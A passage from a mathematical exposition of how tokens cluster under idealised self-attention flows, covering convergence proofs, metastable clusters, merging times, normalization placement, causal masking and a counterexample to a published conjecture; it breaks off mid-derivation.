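When $d\ge 3$, the last factor is at least $1-t_{ij}$, so every term is at least $e^{\beta t_{ij}}(1-t_{ij})^2$, which is positive unless the two tokens coincide. The sum is therefore positive unless all tokens coincide, so at least one of the $d$ directions raises the energy. The omitted terms are never negative because the exponential is convex, and the same proof works for any increasing convex interaction.

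It remains to show that the flow almost never converges to a saddle. For example, the system $dx/dt=-x$, $dy/dt=y$ has a saddle at the origin. Only points on the line $y=0$ flow into it, and that line has zero area. By the centre-stable manifold theorem, the starting points that converge to a general saddle also lie on surfaces of lower dimension. But in the example, a point that starts at a small height $y_0$ above the line takes a time of about $\ln(1/y_0)$ to move away. The theorem sets no limit on such delays, so groups of clusters could last a very long time.

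### The circle

For $d=2$ the last factor in the sum becomes $-t_{ij}$, which is negative for every pair of tokens less than 90 degrees apart, so the argument fails. A ring of tokens that fills a circle also has no room to contract, whereas a ring around the equator of a sphere can slide over a pole and shrink to a point. Criscitiello and colleagues constructed an increasing convex interaction, strong between near tokens and almost absent between distant ones, for which five or more tokens on a circle have a positive probability of never merging.

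The exponential interaction is better behaved. At $\beta=0$ the flow on the circle is the Kuramoto model, a standard description of how coupled oscillators synchronise. Criscitiello and colleagues proved merging for $\beta\le 1$, and the argument of Geshkovski and colleagues covers $\beta\ge n^2/\pi^2$. In *Synchronization of mean-field models on the circle*, Polyanskiy, Rigollet and Yao (2025) covered the values in between by proving merging for every $\beta\ge -0.16$, with or without the softmax denominator.

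Their proof starts from the pull between two tokens at an angle $\theta$, which is $f(\theta)=e^{\beta\cos\theta}\sin\theta$. The pull grows up to some angle $\tau$ and then weakens. For large $\beta$, $\tau$ is about $1/\sqrt\beta$ radians. In a stable arrangement, rotating one group of tokens relative to the rest cannot raise the energy, so some token outside the group must lie within $\tau$ of a token in it. The tokens therefore form a chain with gaps of at most $\tau$. If $n\tau<\pi$, the chain fits in a half-circle, where tokens always merge. This older argument fails when there are many tokens, because a long chain can go all the way around the circle.

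Polyanskiy and colleagues instead look at the total pull $\chi$ as a function of position on the circle. It is zero at every token, and stability requires its slope there to be at least $f'(0)$. Between two neighbouring tokens, $\chi$ must leave zero and return to it with at least that slope, all within a short distance, so it has to bend sharply. They show that the third derivative of $f$ is too small in total to allow this all the way round the circle.

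They also prove that merging fails for $\beta<-2/3$ if $n$ is large or a multiple of 3. When $\beta$ is negative, tokens attend most to the tokens least like them. Three equal groups of tokens 120 degrees apart become stable as $\beta$ drops below $-2/3$, because $f'(120^\circ)$ changes sign there.

### Where the proof uses symmetric, tied weights

Let $A=Q^\top K$ be the score matrix, and replace the exponent in $E$ by $\beta\langle x_i,Ax_j\rangle$. Moving token $i$ now changes $E$ through $Ax_j$ where $i$ attends to $j$, and through $A^\top x_j$ where $j$ attends to $i$. The velocity in the attention flow contains only terms in $Vx_j$. The vectors $Ax_j$, $A^\top x_j$ and $Vx_j$ are equal if $A$ is symmetric and $V=A$.

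The formula for $dE/dt$ also treats $A$ as constant, so the weights must be tied. If they changed with time, the energy would change even while the tokens stood still, and it might fall. Mireles James (2026), in *From Low-Dimensional Chaos to High-Dimensional Dynamics in Self-Attention Systems*, notes that unconstrained matrices generally violate these conditions, and that merged tokens can then keep rotating forever.

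Symmetric, tied weights guarantee that the flow has an energy, but not that the tokens merge into a single cluster. For example, $V=A=-I$ satisfies every condition above, but its tokens repel one another. Chen, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Quantitative Clustering in Mean-Field Transformer Models*, prove that all local maxima of the energy are single clusters if the largest eigenvalue of $A$ is positive, occurs at least three times, and is not exceeded in absolute value by any other eigenvalue. The repeated eigenvalue provides the three directions that the saddle argument needs. There is no reason to expect a trained matrix to have one, so the result does not extend far beyond the identity case.

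### Tokens that start in one hemisphere

The global theorem says nothing about speed. Geshkovski and colleagues obtain an exponential rate when all tokens start in one open hemisphere, meaning that some direction $u$ has $\langle x_i,u\rangle>0$ for every token. Their proof does not use the energy. Let $i$ be the token farthest from $u$, and let $w_{ij}$ be the attention weights. Then

$$\frac{d}{dt}\langle x_i,u\rangle=\sum_j w_{ij}\Big(\langle x_j,u\rangle-\langle x_i,x_j\rangle\langle x_i,u\rangle\Big)\ge 0,$$

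because every other token has at least as large a component along $u$, and no cosine exceeds 1. The farthest token never moves farther away, so all tokens stay in the hemisphere, and they can stop only when they coincide.

This argument requires $V$ to be the identity and the attention weights to be positive. It is more robust than the global theorem because it allows any constant matrices $Q$ and $K$, symmetric or not.

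To get the rate, let $\alpha$ be the smallest cosine between any token and the final meeting point. Every attention weight is at least $1/(ne^{2\beta})$, and once all tokens are within 60 degrees of the meeting point this gives

$$\frac{d\alpha}{dt}\ge\frac{1-\alpha}{2n\,e^{2\beta}}.$$

For 1,000 tokens at $\beta=1$, the bound guarantees only that $1-\alpha$ falls by a factor of $e$ every 14,800 units of time. Once the tokens are close together, $1-\alpha$ shrinks much faster, like $e^{-2t}$ whatever $n$ and $\beta$ are, because the attention weights are nearly equal and each token moves towards the average. The bound is weak because it has to cover every arrangement within the 60 degrees. It also doesn't limit how long the tokens take to get within 60 degrees.

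Random starting points satisfy the hemisphere condition with probability 1 when $d\ge n$, because $n$ random vectors are then linearly independent and some $u$ solves $\langle x_i,u\rangle=1$ for every $i$. ALBERT satisfies $d\ge n$, since its inputs are only about 512 or 1,024 tokens long.

For longer inputs, a formula that Wendel published in 1962 gives the probability that $n$ random points share a hemisphere:

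$$2^{-(n-1)}\sum_{k=0}^{d-1}\binom{n-1}{k}.$$

If $n$ tokens are drawn uniformly at random from the unit sphere in $\mathbb{R}^d$, the probability that some vector $u$ makes an acute angle with all of them is 1/2 at $n=2d$ and falls quickly as $n$ passes that value. In ALBERT's 4,096 dimensions, it is about 0.98 for 8,000 tokens and practically zero for 9,000. Real tokens are not uniformly random, however. If every token makes an acute angle with one particular token, that token can serve as $u$, and the merging result applies to inputs of any length.

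### Two tokens at β = 0

Two tokens share a hemisphere unless they are exactly opposite, and at $\beta=0$ one can solve their motion by hand. Both attention weights are 1/2, so the projection gives

$$\frac{dx_1}{dt}=\tfrac12\,(x_2-\gamma x_1),\qquad \gamma=\langle x_1,x_2\rangle,$$

and the same with the tokens exchanged. Each token contributes $\tfrac12(1-\gamma^2)$ to the change in $\gamma$, so $d\gamma/dt=1-\gamma^2$. Tokens that start at right angles have $\gamma(0)=0$, and the solution is $\gamma(t)=\tanh t$. The angle between them falls from 90 degrees to about 40 at $t=1$ and 15 at $t=2$. At $t=3$ the cosine is 0.995 and the angle is just under 6 degrees.

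Starting near the exceptional configuration only delays merging. Tokens that begin almost opposite, with a cosine of −0.999, follow the same curve 3.8 time units later and reach a cosine of 0.995 at about $t=6.8$.

In the same example, a layer of step size 1 adds the attention output and normalizes, which turns a cosine $\gamma$ into $(3+5\gamma)/(5+3\gamma)$. By the addition formula for tanh, this is the change the flow makes in time $\ln 2\approx 0.69$. After $k$ layers the cosine is $\tanh(k\ln 2)$, which is 0.992 for four layers and 0.998 for five. The layers follow the flow's path, but reaching a given point on it takes about 44% more layers than the time horizon suggests.

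### Infinitely many tokens

When a density replaces the individual tokens, part of the proof still works. Chen and colleagues show that for $d\ge 3$ the only local maxima of the energy are single clusters, as before. But Łojasiewicz's inequality fails near a single cluster. If a share $1-\varepsilon$ of the tokens sits at one pole and $\varepsilon$ at the other, nothing moves, for any $\varepsilon$. As $\varepsilon$ shrinks, these arrangements come arbitrarily close to a single cluster, but their energy stays below the maximum. The inequality would require any nearby arrangement with zero gradient to have the maximum energy. With $n$ tokens the smallest possible share is $1/n$, so the problem does not arise. Chen and colleagues also lack a version of the centre-stable manifold theorem for distributions.

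They prove merging by a different method, for the flow without the softmax denominator. The starting distribution must have a square-integrable density and a nonzero mean. If $|\beta|$ is below some $\beta_0$, the distribution approaches a single point, and after some time $T_0$ its Wasserstein distance from that point is at most $C_0e^{-t/100}$. The constants $\beta_0$, $T_0$ and $C_0$ depend on the starting distribution.

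The condition on the mean is natural because at $\beta=0$ every token moves towards the mean, so no token moves if the mean is zero. For small $\beta$ the flow behaves almost the same way, and Chen and colleagues show that it draws nearly all the tokens into a small cap of the sphere. Within such a cap, the shortfall in energy is at most a constant times the squared gradient. This bound is stronger than Łojasiewicz's inequality and gives exponential convergence.

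The conclusion is false at large $\beta$. With $\beta=100$ on the circle, Chen and colleagues place a third of the tokens in a narrow symmetric lump and the rest in a second lump exactly opposite. Each lump contracts to its centre, so the flow ends in two clusters.

A much smaller $\beta$ is enough if the lumps are very narrow. Consider a token at a small angle $\eta$ from the centre of the smaller lump. Its own lump pulls it back with speed $\tfrac13\eta e^{\beta}$, and the opposite lump pulls it away with speed $\tfrac23\eta e^{-\beta}$. The smaller lump holds together once $e^{2\beta}>2$, or $\beta>0.35$. With shares of 49% and 51%, the threshold is only 0.02. So $\beta_0$ must depend on the starting distribution, as it does in the theorem.

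By the theorem for the circle, $n$ tokens drawn at random from the same density merge into one cluster with probability 1, however large $n$ is. The limit is therefore one cluster if time goes to infinity first, but two if the number of tokens does.

The two results are compatible because merging takes longer when there are more tokens. Random sampling leaves the two lumps an angle $\delta$ of order $1/\sqrt n$ away from being exactly opposite. This offset grows according to $d\delta/dt=e^{-\beta}\delta$ until the lumps meet. A hundred times as many tokens makes the initial offset ten times smaller, which delays the merger by $e^\beta\ln 10$, or about 6.3 units of time at $\beta=1$. The delay grows only logarithmically with $n$, but without limit. The usual error bound for the mean-field limit gives the same time scale, because a sampling error of order $1/\sqrt n$ that grows exponentially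 reaches order 1 at a time proportional to $\log n$.

The delay can be far longer if the dimension grows with the number of tokens. Gao, Yang and Chen (2026), in *Clustered Attractor Manifolds and Dynamical Condensation in Self-Attention*, study layers in which the score of a pair of tokens is $\beta\sqrt d$ times their cosine, with $d=n$ and a step size $\gamma$ of 0.3. If the cosine between any two clusters is at most $1-\Delta$, the attention between clusters is of order $n\,e^{-\beta\sqrt n\,\Delta}$. They estimate that separate small clusters last for about $e^{\beta\sqrt n\,\Delta}/(\gamma n)$ layers. The estimate rests on a scaling argument, not a theorem, but their simulations with 512, 1,024 and 2,048 tokens follow it.

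For $\beta=0.5$ and clusters nearly at right angles, so that $\Delta$ is close to 1, the formula gives a merging time of roughly 500 layers with 512 tokens and 11 million layers with 2,048. A network with 60 layers would stop long before its clusters merged, so the limit of many tokens describes it better than the limit of infinite time.

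## How much depth merging takes in the idealised flow

The single-cluster theorem gives no upper bound on how long merging takes, so it describes the output of a stack of 24 or 60 layers only if the flow merges the tokens within that depth.

For large $\beta$, tokens that start close together merge quickly, and the resulting groups stay apart for a very long time. Physicists call such a long-lived but temporary arrangement metastable.

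### Groups that form quickly and last

Geshkovski, Koubbi and colleagues (2024), in *Dynamic metastability in the self-attention model*, proved this for tokens that start in well-separated groups. Each token's cosine with the centre of its group must be at least $1-\varepsilon$. Let $\alpha$ be the largest cosine between tokens of different groups, measured after widening each group's region from $\varepsilon$ to $2\varepsilon$. If $\beta$ is large enough for the given $n$, $\varepsilon$ and $\alpha$, there are times $T_1<T_2$ with

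$$T_1\le 2n\,e^{8\varepsilon\beta}+e\,n\lambda\,\frac{\beta^2}{\beta-1},\qquad T_2\ge\frac{\varepsilon}{n}\,e^{(1-\alpha)\beta}.$$

No token leaves its widened region before $T_2$. Between $T_1$ and $T_2$, the squared distance between any two tokens in the same group is at most $2e^{-\lambda\beta}$, where $\lambda$ is a constant below $1-\alpha$.

The groups last a long time because the softmax denominator for each token contains the token's own score $e^{\beta}$. The weight it gives any token of another group is therefore at most $e^{-(1-\alpha)\beta}$, and the other groups together pull it at a speed of at most $n\,e^{-(1-\alpha)\beta}$. Each group pulls its own outermost token inwards, so only the weak pull of the other groups can carry that token away.

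Rigollet summarises $T_1$ as being of order $\beta$, but the bound gives this only if $\varepsilon$ shrinks like $1/\beta$. For a fixed $\varepsilon$, its first term grows exponentially. Geshkovski and colleagues believe that their estimate is too pessimistic, and a simple calculation supports them. Suppose that many tokens form a Gaussian bump with standard deviation $s$ in each direction, on a patch small enough to treat as flat. The softmax average then moves each token towards the centre at a speed proportional to its distance from it, and

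$$\frac{d(s^2)}{dt}=-\frac{2s^2}{1+\beta s^2}.$$

A bump shrinks from $s_0$ to $s_1$ in time $\ln(s_0/s_1)+\tfrac{\beta}{2}(s_0^2-s_1^2)$. At $\beta=30$, it needs about 2.5 units to shrink from 0.1 to 0.01, and about 7.7 to shrink from 0.5 to 0.01. The second term is proportional to $\beta$, and the time does not depend on the number of tokens. The bound contains a factor $n$ because the proof uses only the pull between the two tokens farthest apart in a group.

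For 32 tokens in groups at right angles, with $\varepsilon=0.01$ and $\beta=30$, the theorem guarantees that the groups are tight by about time 1,400 and that no token escapes before about time 27,000. A 60-layer network with step size 1 reaches only time 60, so only the guarantee against escape is useful for it.

The condition on $\beta$ is also strict. Geshkovski and colleagues illustrate the theorem with five tokens on a circle at $\beta=4$, where two groups form by time 9 and last until about time 356. No arrangement of five tokens satisfies the condition at $\beta=4$, so this metastability occurs well outside the range that the proof covers.

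They also explain both time scales with a general argument about gradient flows from Otto and Reznikoff (2007). Suppose the energy rises steeply from either side to a nearly flat ridge, along which its slope is at most $\delta$. The flow approaches the ridge exponentially fast, so it comes within about $\delta$ of it after a time proportional to $\log(1/\delta)$. It then moves along the ridge at a speed of about $\delta$ and needs a time of order $1/\delta$ to move a noticeable distance. For separated clusters, $\delta$ is about $e^{-\lambda\beta}$, so these times are of order $\beta$ and $e^{\lambda\beta}$. Geshkovski and colleagues checked the conditions on the circle, mainly for the flow without the softmax denominator.

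### Mergers in pairs

Two clusters whose cosine is $c$ attract each other with a strength of about $e^{-\beta(1-c)}$, so the closest pair moves first. Bruno, Pasqualotto and Agazzi (2025), in *A multiscale analysis of mean-field transformers in the moderate interaction regime*, measure time in units of $e^{\beta(1-c)}$ for the closest pair. They prove that, as $\beta\to\infty$, these two clusters approach each other along the shortest arc while all the others stand still. The proof assumes that one pair is strictly the closest and that each cluster has already shrunk to a point, and it stops just before the two clusters meet. Geshkovski, Koubbi and colleagues followed the flow through successive mergers, but for a modified flow on the circle and specially chosen starting points. In that setting, the energy rises in steps, with a long plateau before each merger.

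The mergers happen one at a time only if the differences between the cosines are large compared with $1/\beta$. If the closest pair has cosine 0.5 and the next 0.3, the second time scale is $e^{0.2\beta}$ times the first. This is a factor of 55 at $\beta=20$, but only 2.7 at $\beta=5$, where the two mergers would overlap.

Bruno and colleagues place these mergers last in a sequence of three phases. The first phase depends on the weight matrices, and nothing happens in it when those matrices are all the identity. The second lasts a time of order $\beta$. During it, the distribution of tokens follows the heat equation run backwards, which sharpens bumps as in the Gaussian example. Bruno and colleagues describe the whole picture as not yet fully rigorous. The backward heat equation is unstable, and their result for it holds only until the first bump collapses to a point. It is a conjecture that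 the collapsed bumps then stay put until the mergers begin.

### How many clusters form

The attraction between two tokens is strongest when they are about $1/\sqrt\beta$ radians apart, and the number of such intervals that fit around a circle is proportional to $\sqrt\beta$. Two estimates made with more care give nearly the same scaling.

Bruno, Pasqualotto and Agazzi (2024), in *Emergence of meta-stable clustering in mean-field transformer models*, start from tokens placed uniformly at random on a circle. Chance leaves small ripples in their density, and the flow amplifies each ripple at its own rate. Attention blurs the density over a width of about $1/\sqrt\beta$, which weakens a ripple with $k$ waves by a factor $e^{-k^2/(2\beta)}$. Ripples with more waves are steeper and have less distance to cover, which adds a factor $k^2$. With the softmax denominator and large $\beta$, the growth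 rate is therefore about

$$\frac{k^2}{\beta}\,e^{-k^2/(2\beta)},$$

which is largest at $k=\sqrt{2\beta}$. This gives 3.2 at $\beta=5$ and 3.7 at $\beta=7$. The exact calculation of Bruno and colleagues gives 3 and 4, and they found 3 and 4 clusters in simulations with 10,000 tokens.

The largest growth rate is about 0.74 whatever $\beta$ is. Ripples start at about $1/\sqrt n$ in size, so they become visible after about $0.68\ln n$ units, which is about 6 for 10,000 tokens and 9 for a million. Bruno and colleagues prove the logarithmic growth for the flow without the softmax denominator. They assume without proof that the ripples finally contract to exactly $k$ equal clusters.

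The other estimate counts the peaks of a smoothed density, formed by placing a Gaussian bump of width $1/\sqrt\beta$ on every token. Each token in the attention flow climbs this density, so Rigollet concludes that the number of peaks should predict the number of clusters. For tokens drawn from a normal distribution on a line, *On the number of modes of Gaussian kernel density estimators* (2024) gives an expected number of peaks of order $\sqrt{\beta\log\beta}$. Almost all of them lie in the sparse outer parts of the distribution, with a single peak in the middle, so the clusters would be very unequal in size. The density changes as the tokens move, so a count of the initial peaks is only a prediction.

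Neither count carries over to high dimension. On a sphere in $d$ dimensions, the number of patches of width $1/\sqrt\beta$ grows like $\beta^{(d-1)/2}$. The ripple method still identifies a dominant pattern, but it does not determine the number of clusters. For example, if the pattern corresponds to $k=3$, there must be at least $d+1$ clusters. *Perceptrons and localization of attention's mean-field landscape* (Álvarez-López, Geshkovski and Ruiz-Balet, 2026) also gives an upper bound of order $\sqrt\beta$ on the number of heavy clusters when tokens repel one another and a feed-forward block acts on them. That bound is also for the circle.

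The number of clusters also affects how long they last. If $\sqrt{2\beta}$ clusters are evenly spaced around the circle, neighbours are closer together at larger $\beta$, and the exponent $\beta(1-c)$ stays near $\pi^2$. For large $\beta$, any unevenness in the spacing then grows by a factor of $e$ about every 260 units. So tokens that start evenly spread form more clusters as $\beta$ grows, but these clusters do not last exponentially longer. The lifetime $e^{(1-\alpha)\beta}$ applies to groups whose separation is fixed in advance.

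### A model with one cosine

Random vectors in high dimension are nearly at right angles, so a simpler model, in which every pair of tokens starts with the same cosine $\rho$, gives actual merging times. The flow acts on all the tokens in the same way, so every pair continues to share a common cosine, and one equation describes the whole system.

To derive it, follow the cosine between tokens $i$ and $k$. Token $i$ gives each other token the weight $w=e^{\beta\rho}/(e^\beta+(n-1)e^{\beta\rho})$. Its attention to itself does not change its direction. Its attention to $k$ contributes $w(1-\rho^2)$ to the rate of change, and each of the $n-2$ remaining tokens contributes $w(\rho-\rho^2)$. Token $k$ moves in the same way, which doubles the total:

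$$\frac{d\rho}{dt}=\frac{2e^{\beta\rho}(1-\rho)\,(1+(n-1)\rho)}{e^\beta+(n-1)e^{\beta\rho}}.$$

At $\rho=0$ the rate is $2/(e^\beta+n-1)$. The time to reach a cosine of 0.99 is the integral of $1/(d\rho/dt)$ from 0 to 0.99. For 32 tokens:

| $\beta$ | Initial rate | Time until $\rho=0.99$ |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.059 | 4.1 |
| 3 | 0.039 | 4.7 |
| 5 | 0.011 | 8.4 |
| 7 | 0.0018 | 31 |
| 9 | 0.00025 | 178 |

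With step size 1, a 24-layer stack would have time to merge its tokens at $\beta=5$ but not at $\beta=7$, and a 60-layer stack at $\beta=7$ but not at $\beta=9$. Most of the merging time passes while the cosine between tokens is still small. At $\beta=9$, the cosine takes about 140 of the 178 time units to reach 0.1. If the tokens start with a cosine of 0.3, they reach 0.99 in 6.6 units.

Geshkovski and colleagues derived the equation in *A Mathematical Perspective on Transformers* and proved that random tokens follow it closely when the dimension is high enough. The guarantee holds with probability at least $1-2n^2d^{-1/64}$. For 32 tokens this bound is positive only if $d$ exceeds $2^{704}$, so the theorem covers no real network. In their simulations, though, the equation worked well at a much lower dimension. They simulated 32 tokens from 1,024 random starting arrangements and recorded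 when cosines exceeded 0.999. In 1,024 dimensions, the boundary between merged and unmerged tokens nearly coincided with the prediction. In 8 dimensions the boundary was blurred, and between the two regimes the tokens formed several clusters, which a model with a single cosine cannot represent.

### Where the normalization sits

The attention flow corresponds to normalization after each layer. When a model normalizes the input to each layer instead, the token vectors can grow longer. Karagodin, Ge and colleagues (2025), in *Normalization in Attention Dynamics*, write each token as a length $r$ times a direction. In this case, the direction moves at $1/r$ times its speed in the attention flow, and $r$ grows at a rate equal to the component of the attention output along the token.

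Near a single cluster, the gap $1-\rho$ shrinks at the relative rate 2 with normalization after the layer, so it decays like $e^{-2t}$. With normalization before the layer, the length $r$ grows by about 1 per unit of time because the directions nearly agree. The gap then shrinks at the relative rate $2/r\approx2/t$, so it decays like $1/t^2$. Reducing a small gap by a factor of 100 takes 2.3 units of time in the first case and $9r_0$ in the second, where $r_0$ is the length at the start of this stage.

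These rates describe only the last stage of merging, and the two placements of normalization can differ far more in the earlier stages. If 32 tokens of length 1 start at right angles, then at $\beta=1$ they need about 12 units to reach a cosine of 0.99 with normalization before the layer, compared with 4.1 with normalization after it. At $\beta=5$ they need at least 780 units, compared with 8.4. At $\beta=9$ with normalization before the layer, a token attends almost only to itself, so its length grows by nearly 1 per unit while its direction hardly changes, and merging takes more than $10^{76}$ units. Karagodin and colleagues prove that tokens always merge under this placement if $n<e^\beta$. That condition holds at $\beta=9$, but the merging would take more depth than any possible network could have.

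This extreme delay depends on the value matrix being the identity, which makes a token grow longer when it attends to itself. Karagodin and colleagues note that token lengths in randomly initialised networks grow like $\sqrt t$ instead. With $r=\sqrt t$, the final decay would be $e^{-4\sqrt t}$, which lies between the other two.

The paper also compares designs that normalize the output of attention. Averaging many unrelated tokens gives a short vector, and rescaling it to length 1 speeds up the early layers. For 32 tokens of length 1 at $\beta=1$, the initial rate rises from 0.059 to 0.32. At $\beta=9$ there is no gain, because the output already has a length close to 1. Peri-LN normalizes both the input and the output of attention, but its final decay is still the slow $1/t^2$. nGPT normalizes the output and then the token. The paper lists nGPT among the slow schemes in one remark, but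 the paper's own equation gives exponential decay when the step size is constant.

### Attention sharpness and input length

As the number of tokens $n$ grows, each token's weight on itself shrinks, and attention approaches a plain average unless $\beta$ grows too. Several methods for long inputs therefore increase $\beta$ with $n$. Qwen, SSMax and SWAN-GPT use $\log n$, while YaRN uses $(\log n)^2$. Chen, Lin and colleagues (2025) prove in *Critical attention scaling in long-context transformers* that $\log n$ is the critical order when all pairs of tokens have the same cosine $\rho$ between 0 and 1.

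Set $\beta=\gamma\log n$, where $\gamma$ is now a constant and not a step size. In the softmax, a token's own term is $e^\beta=n^\gamma$, and the other terms add up to about $n\cdot n^{\gamma\rho}=n^{1+\gamma\rho}$. The two are equal when $\gamma=1/(1-\rho)$, which is 2 for $\rho=0.5$. Below this value the token averages over all the tokens, and above it, it attends only to itself.

At the critical value, the output is half the token itself and half the average of all tokens. The average has squared length $\rho$ and inner product $\rho$ with each token, so the output has squared length $\tfrac14+\tfrac12\rho+\tfrac14\rho=\tfrac14(1+3\rho)$. Two outputs have inner product $\rho$. As $n\to\infty$, their cosine is therefore

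$$\frac{4\rho}{1+3\rho},$$

or 0.8 for $\rho=0.5$. Below the critical value the output cosine is 1, and above it the cosine stays at 0.5.

These values are for the attention output alone, and a residual connection weakens the effect. When the layer adds the attention output to a token of length 1, the cosines below, at and above the critical value become 0.8, 0.64 and 0.5. For a token of length 10, they become 0.55, 0.52 and 0.50. The transition is gradual at realistic input lengths. With 1,000 tokens and $\rho=0.5$, a token's attention weight on itself is about 15% at $\gamma=1.5$, 50% at $\gamma=2$ and 85% at $\gamma=2.5$.

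The theorem concerns a single layer, and the critical $\gamma$ changes as the tokens move. Once the cosine has risen from 0.5 to 0.8, the critical $\gamma$ is 5, so a next layer with $\gamma=2$ is far below it and averages almost uniformly. A deep stack with fixed $\gamma$ therefore does not stay at the critical point. Chen and colleagues also treat cosines that vary between $\rho_1$ and $\rho_2$. The smallest cosine rises when $\gamma$ is below $1/(1-\rho_1)$, and the layer leaves all directions unchanged when $\gamma$ is above $1/(1-\rho_2)$. For cosines between 0.2 and 0.8, these results do not determine what happens when $\gamma$ is between 1.25 and 5.

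The order $\log n$ also depends on how scores are distributed. If the scores were independent standard Gaussians, the largest would be about $\sqrt{2\log n}$. Its term $e^{\beta\sqrt{2\log n}}$ would match the typical sum $n\,e^{\beta^2/2}$ at $\beta=\sqrt{2\log n}$, which is much smaller than $\log n$. *Scaling Limits of Long-Context Transformers* (2026) covers a fixed query attending to a random context, where attention concentrates on a bounded number of tokens at $\beta\approx\log n$.

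### From flow time to layers

All these times assume that attention moves a token of length 1 by exactly the softmax average. If the value matrix is instead $c$ times the identity and the token has length $r$, one layer turns the token about as far as the flow does in time $c/r$, provided $c/r$ is small. A stack covers a total flow time equal to the sum of $c/r$ over its layers. With $c=0.1$ and $r=1$, 24 layers cover 2.4 units of time, and even the tokens at $\beta=1$ in the table would not merge. With normalization before the layer and $c=1$, tokens that start at length 1 and lengthen by 1 in every layer cover only about $\ln 61\approx4.1$ units in 60 layers.

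When a Transformer adds a layer's output without a scaling factor, its step size is formally 1, but this doesn't determine $c$ or $r$. Trained value matrices are not multiples of the identity, and each head has its own, so no single $c$ exists. Even simplified models need a conversion from layers to flow time. Gao and colleagues replace each token by 0.7 times itself plus 0.3 times the attention average and then normalize, which amounts to a step of $0.3/0.7\approx0.43$ in the flow, so 60 of their layers cover about 26 units of flow time.

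An error in the step size changes the predicted number of layers proportionally, but an error in $\beta$ can change it exponentially. Raising $\beta$ from 7 to 9 delays merging as much as cutting the step size to about a sixth. At $\beta=9$, changing the starting cosine from 0 to 0.3 makes merging 27 times faster. Predicting how much depth merging takes in a trained network therefore requires estimates of the step size, the sharpness of attention and the starting cosines.

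For a network with tied weights, one can also test whether depth limits merging by applying the same layer more times. Geshkovski and colleagues ran ALBERT on one Wikipedia paragraph for 48 layers instead of 24, and the share of token pairs with cosine similarity near 1 kept growing. In that example, the tokens had not finished merging by the network's normal depth.

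## What changes with general weights, causal masks and feed-forward blocks

All the merging times above assume that the value matrix is a positive multiple of the identity. The first clustering theorems allowed a wider range of value matrices but left out normalization. Geshkovski, Letrouit and colleagues (2023), in *The Emergence of Clusters in Self-Attention Dynamics*, studied tied weights and the equation

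$$\frac{dx_i}{dt}=\sum_{j=1}^n w_{ij}\,Vx_j.$$

### The value matrix without normalization

Tokens can grow without limit under this equation, so Geshkovski and colleagues tracked the rescaled tokens $z_i=e^{-tV}x_i$, which removes the growth due to $V$ alone. For $V=I$, each rescaled token moves towards a weighted average of the others. The scores contain a factor $e^{2t}$, so the softmax puts more and more of its weight on the highest-scoring token, as if $\beta$ grew without limit. In one dimension with $Q=K=V=1$, every positive token ends up attending to the largest token and every negative token to the most negative one.

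The limit depends on the eigenvalues of $V$, the factors by which it stretches its eigenvectors.

| Value matrix | Where the tokens go |
|---|---|
| $V=I$ | Rescaled tokens reach the origin or the boundary of a convex polytope |
| Leading eigenvalue positive and simple | Rescaled tokens approach at most three parallel hyperplanes |
| Leading eigenvalue positive and repeated | The polytope result holds in the leading directions only |
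| $V=-I$ | All tokens shrink to the origin |

Each row also needs a condition on $Q$ and $K$; in the first row, for example, $Q^\top K$ must be positive definite. In simulations with $V=I$, the tokens gather at a few corners of the polytope, which point in different directions and stay apart. On the sphere, the same value matrix brings all tokens to one point. Normalization keeps the sharpness of attention fixed, so the single-cluster theorem depends on normalization as well as on the weights.

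In the second row, the coordinate along the leading eigenvector $\xi$ settles on one of at most three values, usually one positive and one negative. In the original tokens this coordinate grows fastest, so nearly every token ends up pointing along $\xi$ or $-\xi$. Geshkovski and colleagues found that two of the 16 heads in an ALBERT model meet the conditions. Among random Gaussian matrices of dimension 128, about 14% have a leading eigenvalue that is real, positive and simple, and this share tends to zero as the dimension grows.

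### Causal attention and two conjectures

With a causal mask, the flow no longer has a single energy for all tokens, but one can solve for the tokens in order, because no token affects an earlier one. The first token follows $V$ alone, so it is $e^{tV}x_1(0)$ divided by its length. If the eigenvalue of $V$ with the largest real part is real and simple, with unit eigenvector $\xi$, the first token converges to $\xi$ or $-\xi$ from almost every starting point.

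Karagodin, Polyanskiy and Rigollet (2024), in *Clustering in Causal Attention Masking*, proved that for $V=I$ all tokens converge to the starting position of the first token, from almost every start and for any $Q$ and $K$. They then made two conjectures for other value matrices, again for any $Q$ and $K$ and almost every start:

- **Conjecture 1.** If the eigenvalues of $V$ are positive and all different, every token converges to $\xi$ or $-\xi$.
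- **Conjecture 2.** If the largest eigenvalue is positive and repeated, and $V$ stretches all perpendicular directions less, all tokens converge to a single point in its eigenspace.

They reasoned that each token's own value vector pulls it towards the nearer of $\xi$ and $-\xi$, while the earlier tokens attract it if the top eigenvalue of $V$ is positive and repel it if that eigenvalue is negative. In their simulations, a negative top eigenvalue produces spread-out clouds instead of points. Some heads in ALBERT have a negative top eigenvalue. They expected the outcome to depend on the eigenvalues of $V$ and not on $Q$, $K$ or $\beta$.

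Masked tokens also form long-lived clusters. In a simulation with 200 tokens on the circle, identity matrices and $\beta=64$, seven clusters formed by time 150 and lasted until at least time 500. Karagodin and colleagues trace the clusters to tokens that start far from all earlier ones. Such a token barely moves, because only its predecessors influence it and they are all distant. Their bound guarantees that if the tenth token starts at least 0.6 radians from its nine predecessors, it moves less than 0.05 radians before time 25. They also prove that if some well-separated tokens are held fixed, all the others end up next to one of them. They have not bounded how long this takes, so they cannot yet prove that the clusters form before their centres drift.

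### A counterexample to the first conjecture

*Attention Can Hold Tokens Apart* (Yi, 2026) disproves Conjecture 1 with two tokens in the plane. The value matrix is $V=\mathrm{diag}(8,3)$, so $\xi=(1,0)$. The score matrix, with $\beta$ absorbed into it, is $A=\mathrm{diag}(0,\tfrac{25}{9}\ln 2)$. The tokens are $x_1=(1,0)$ and $x_2=(-\tfrac45,\tfrac35)$.

The first token does not move, because $Vx_1=8x_1$ has no component along the circle. For the second token, the score with the first is 0, since $Ax_1=0$, and its score with itself is $\tfrac{25}{9}\ln2\cdot\tfrac{9}{25}=\ln 2$. The softmax turns these scores into weights in the ratio $1:2$, which are $\tfrac13$ and $\tfrac23$. The attention output is therefore

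$$\tfrac13(8,0)+\tfrac23\left(-\tfrac{32}{5},\tfrac95\right)=\left(-\tfrac85,\tfrac65\right)=2x_2.$$

This points along $x_2$, so its projection onto the circle is zero and the second token does not move either.

To check stability, perturb each token slightly. The first returns at rate $3-8=-5$. The second, at angle $\theta$ with the first held at $(1,0)$, obeys

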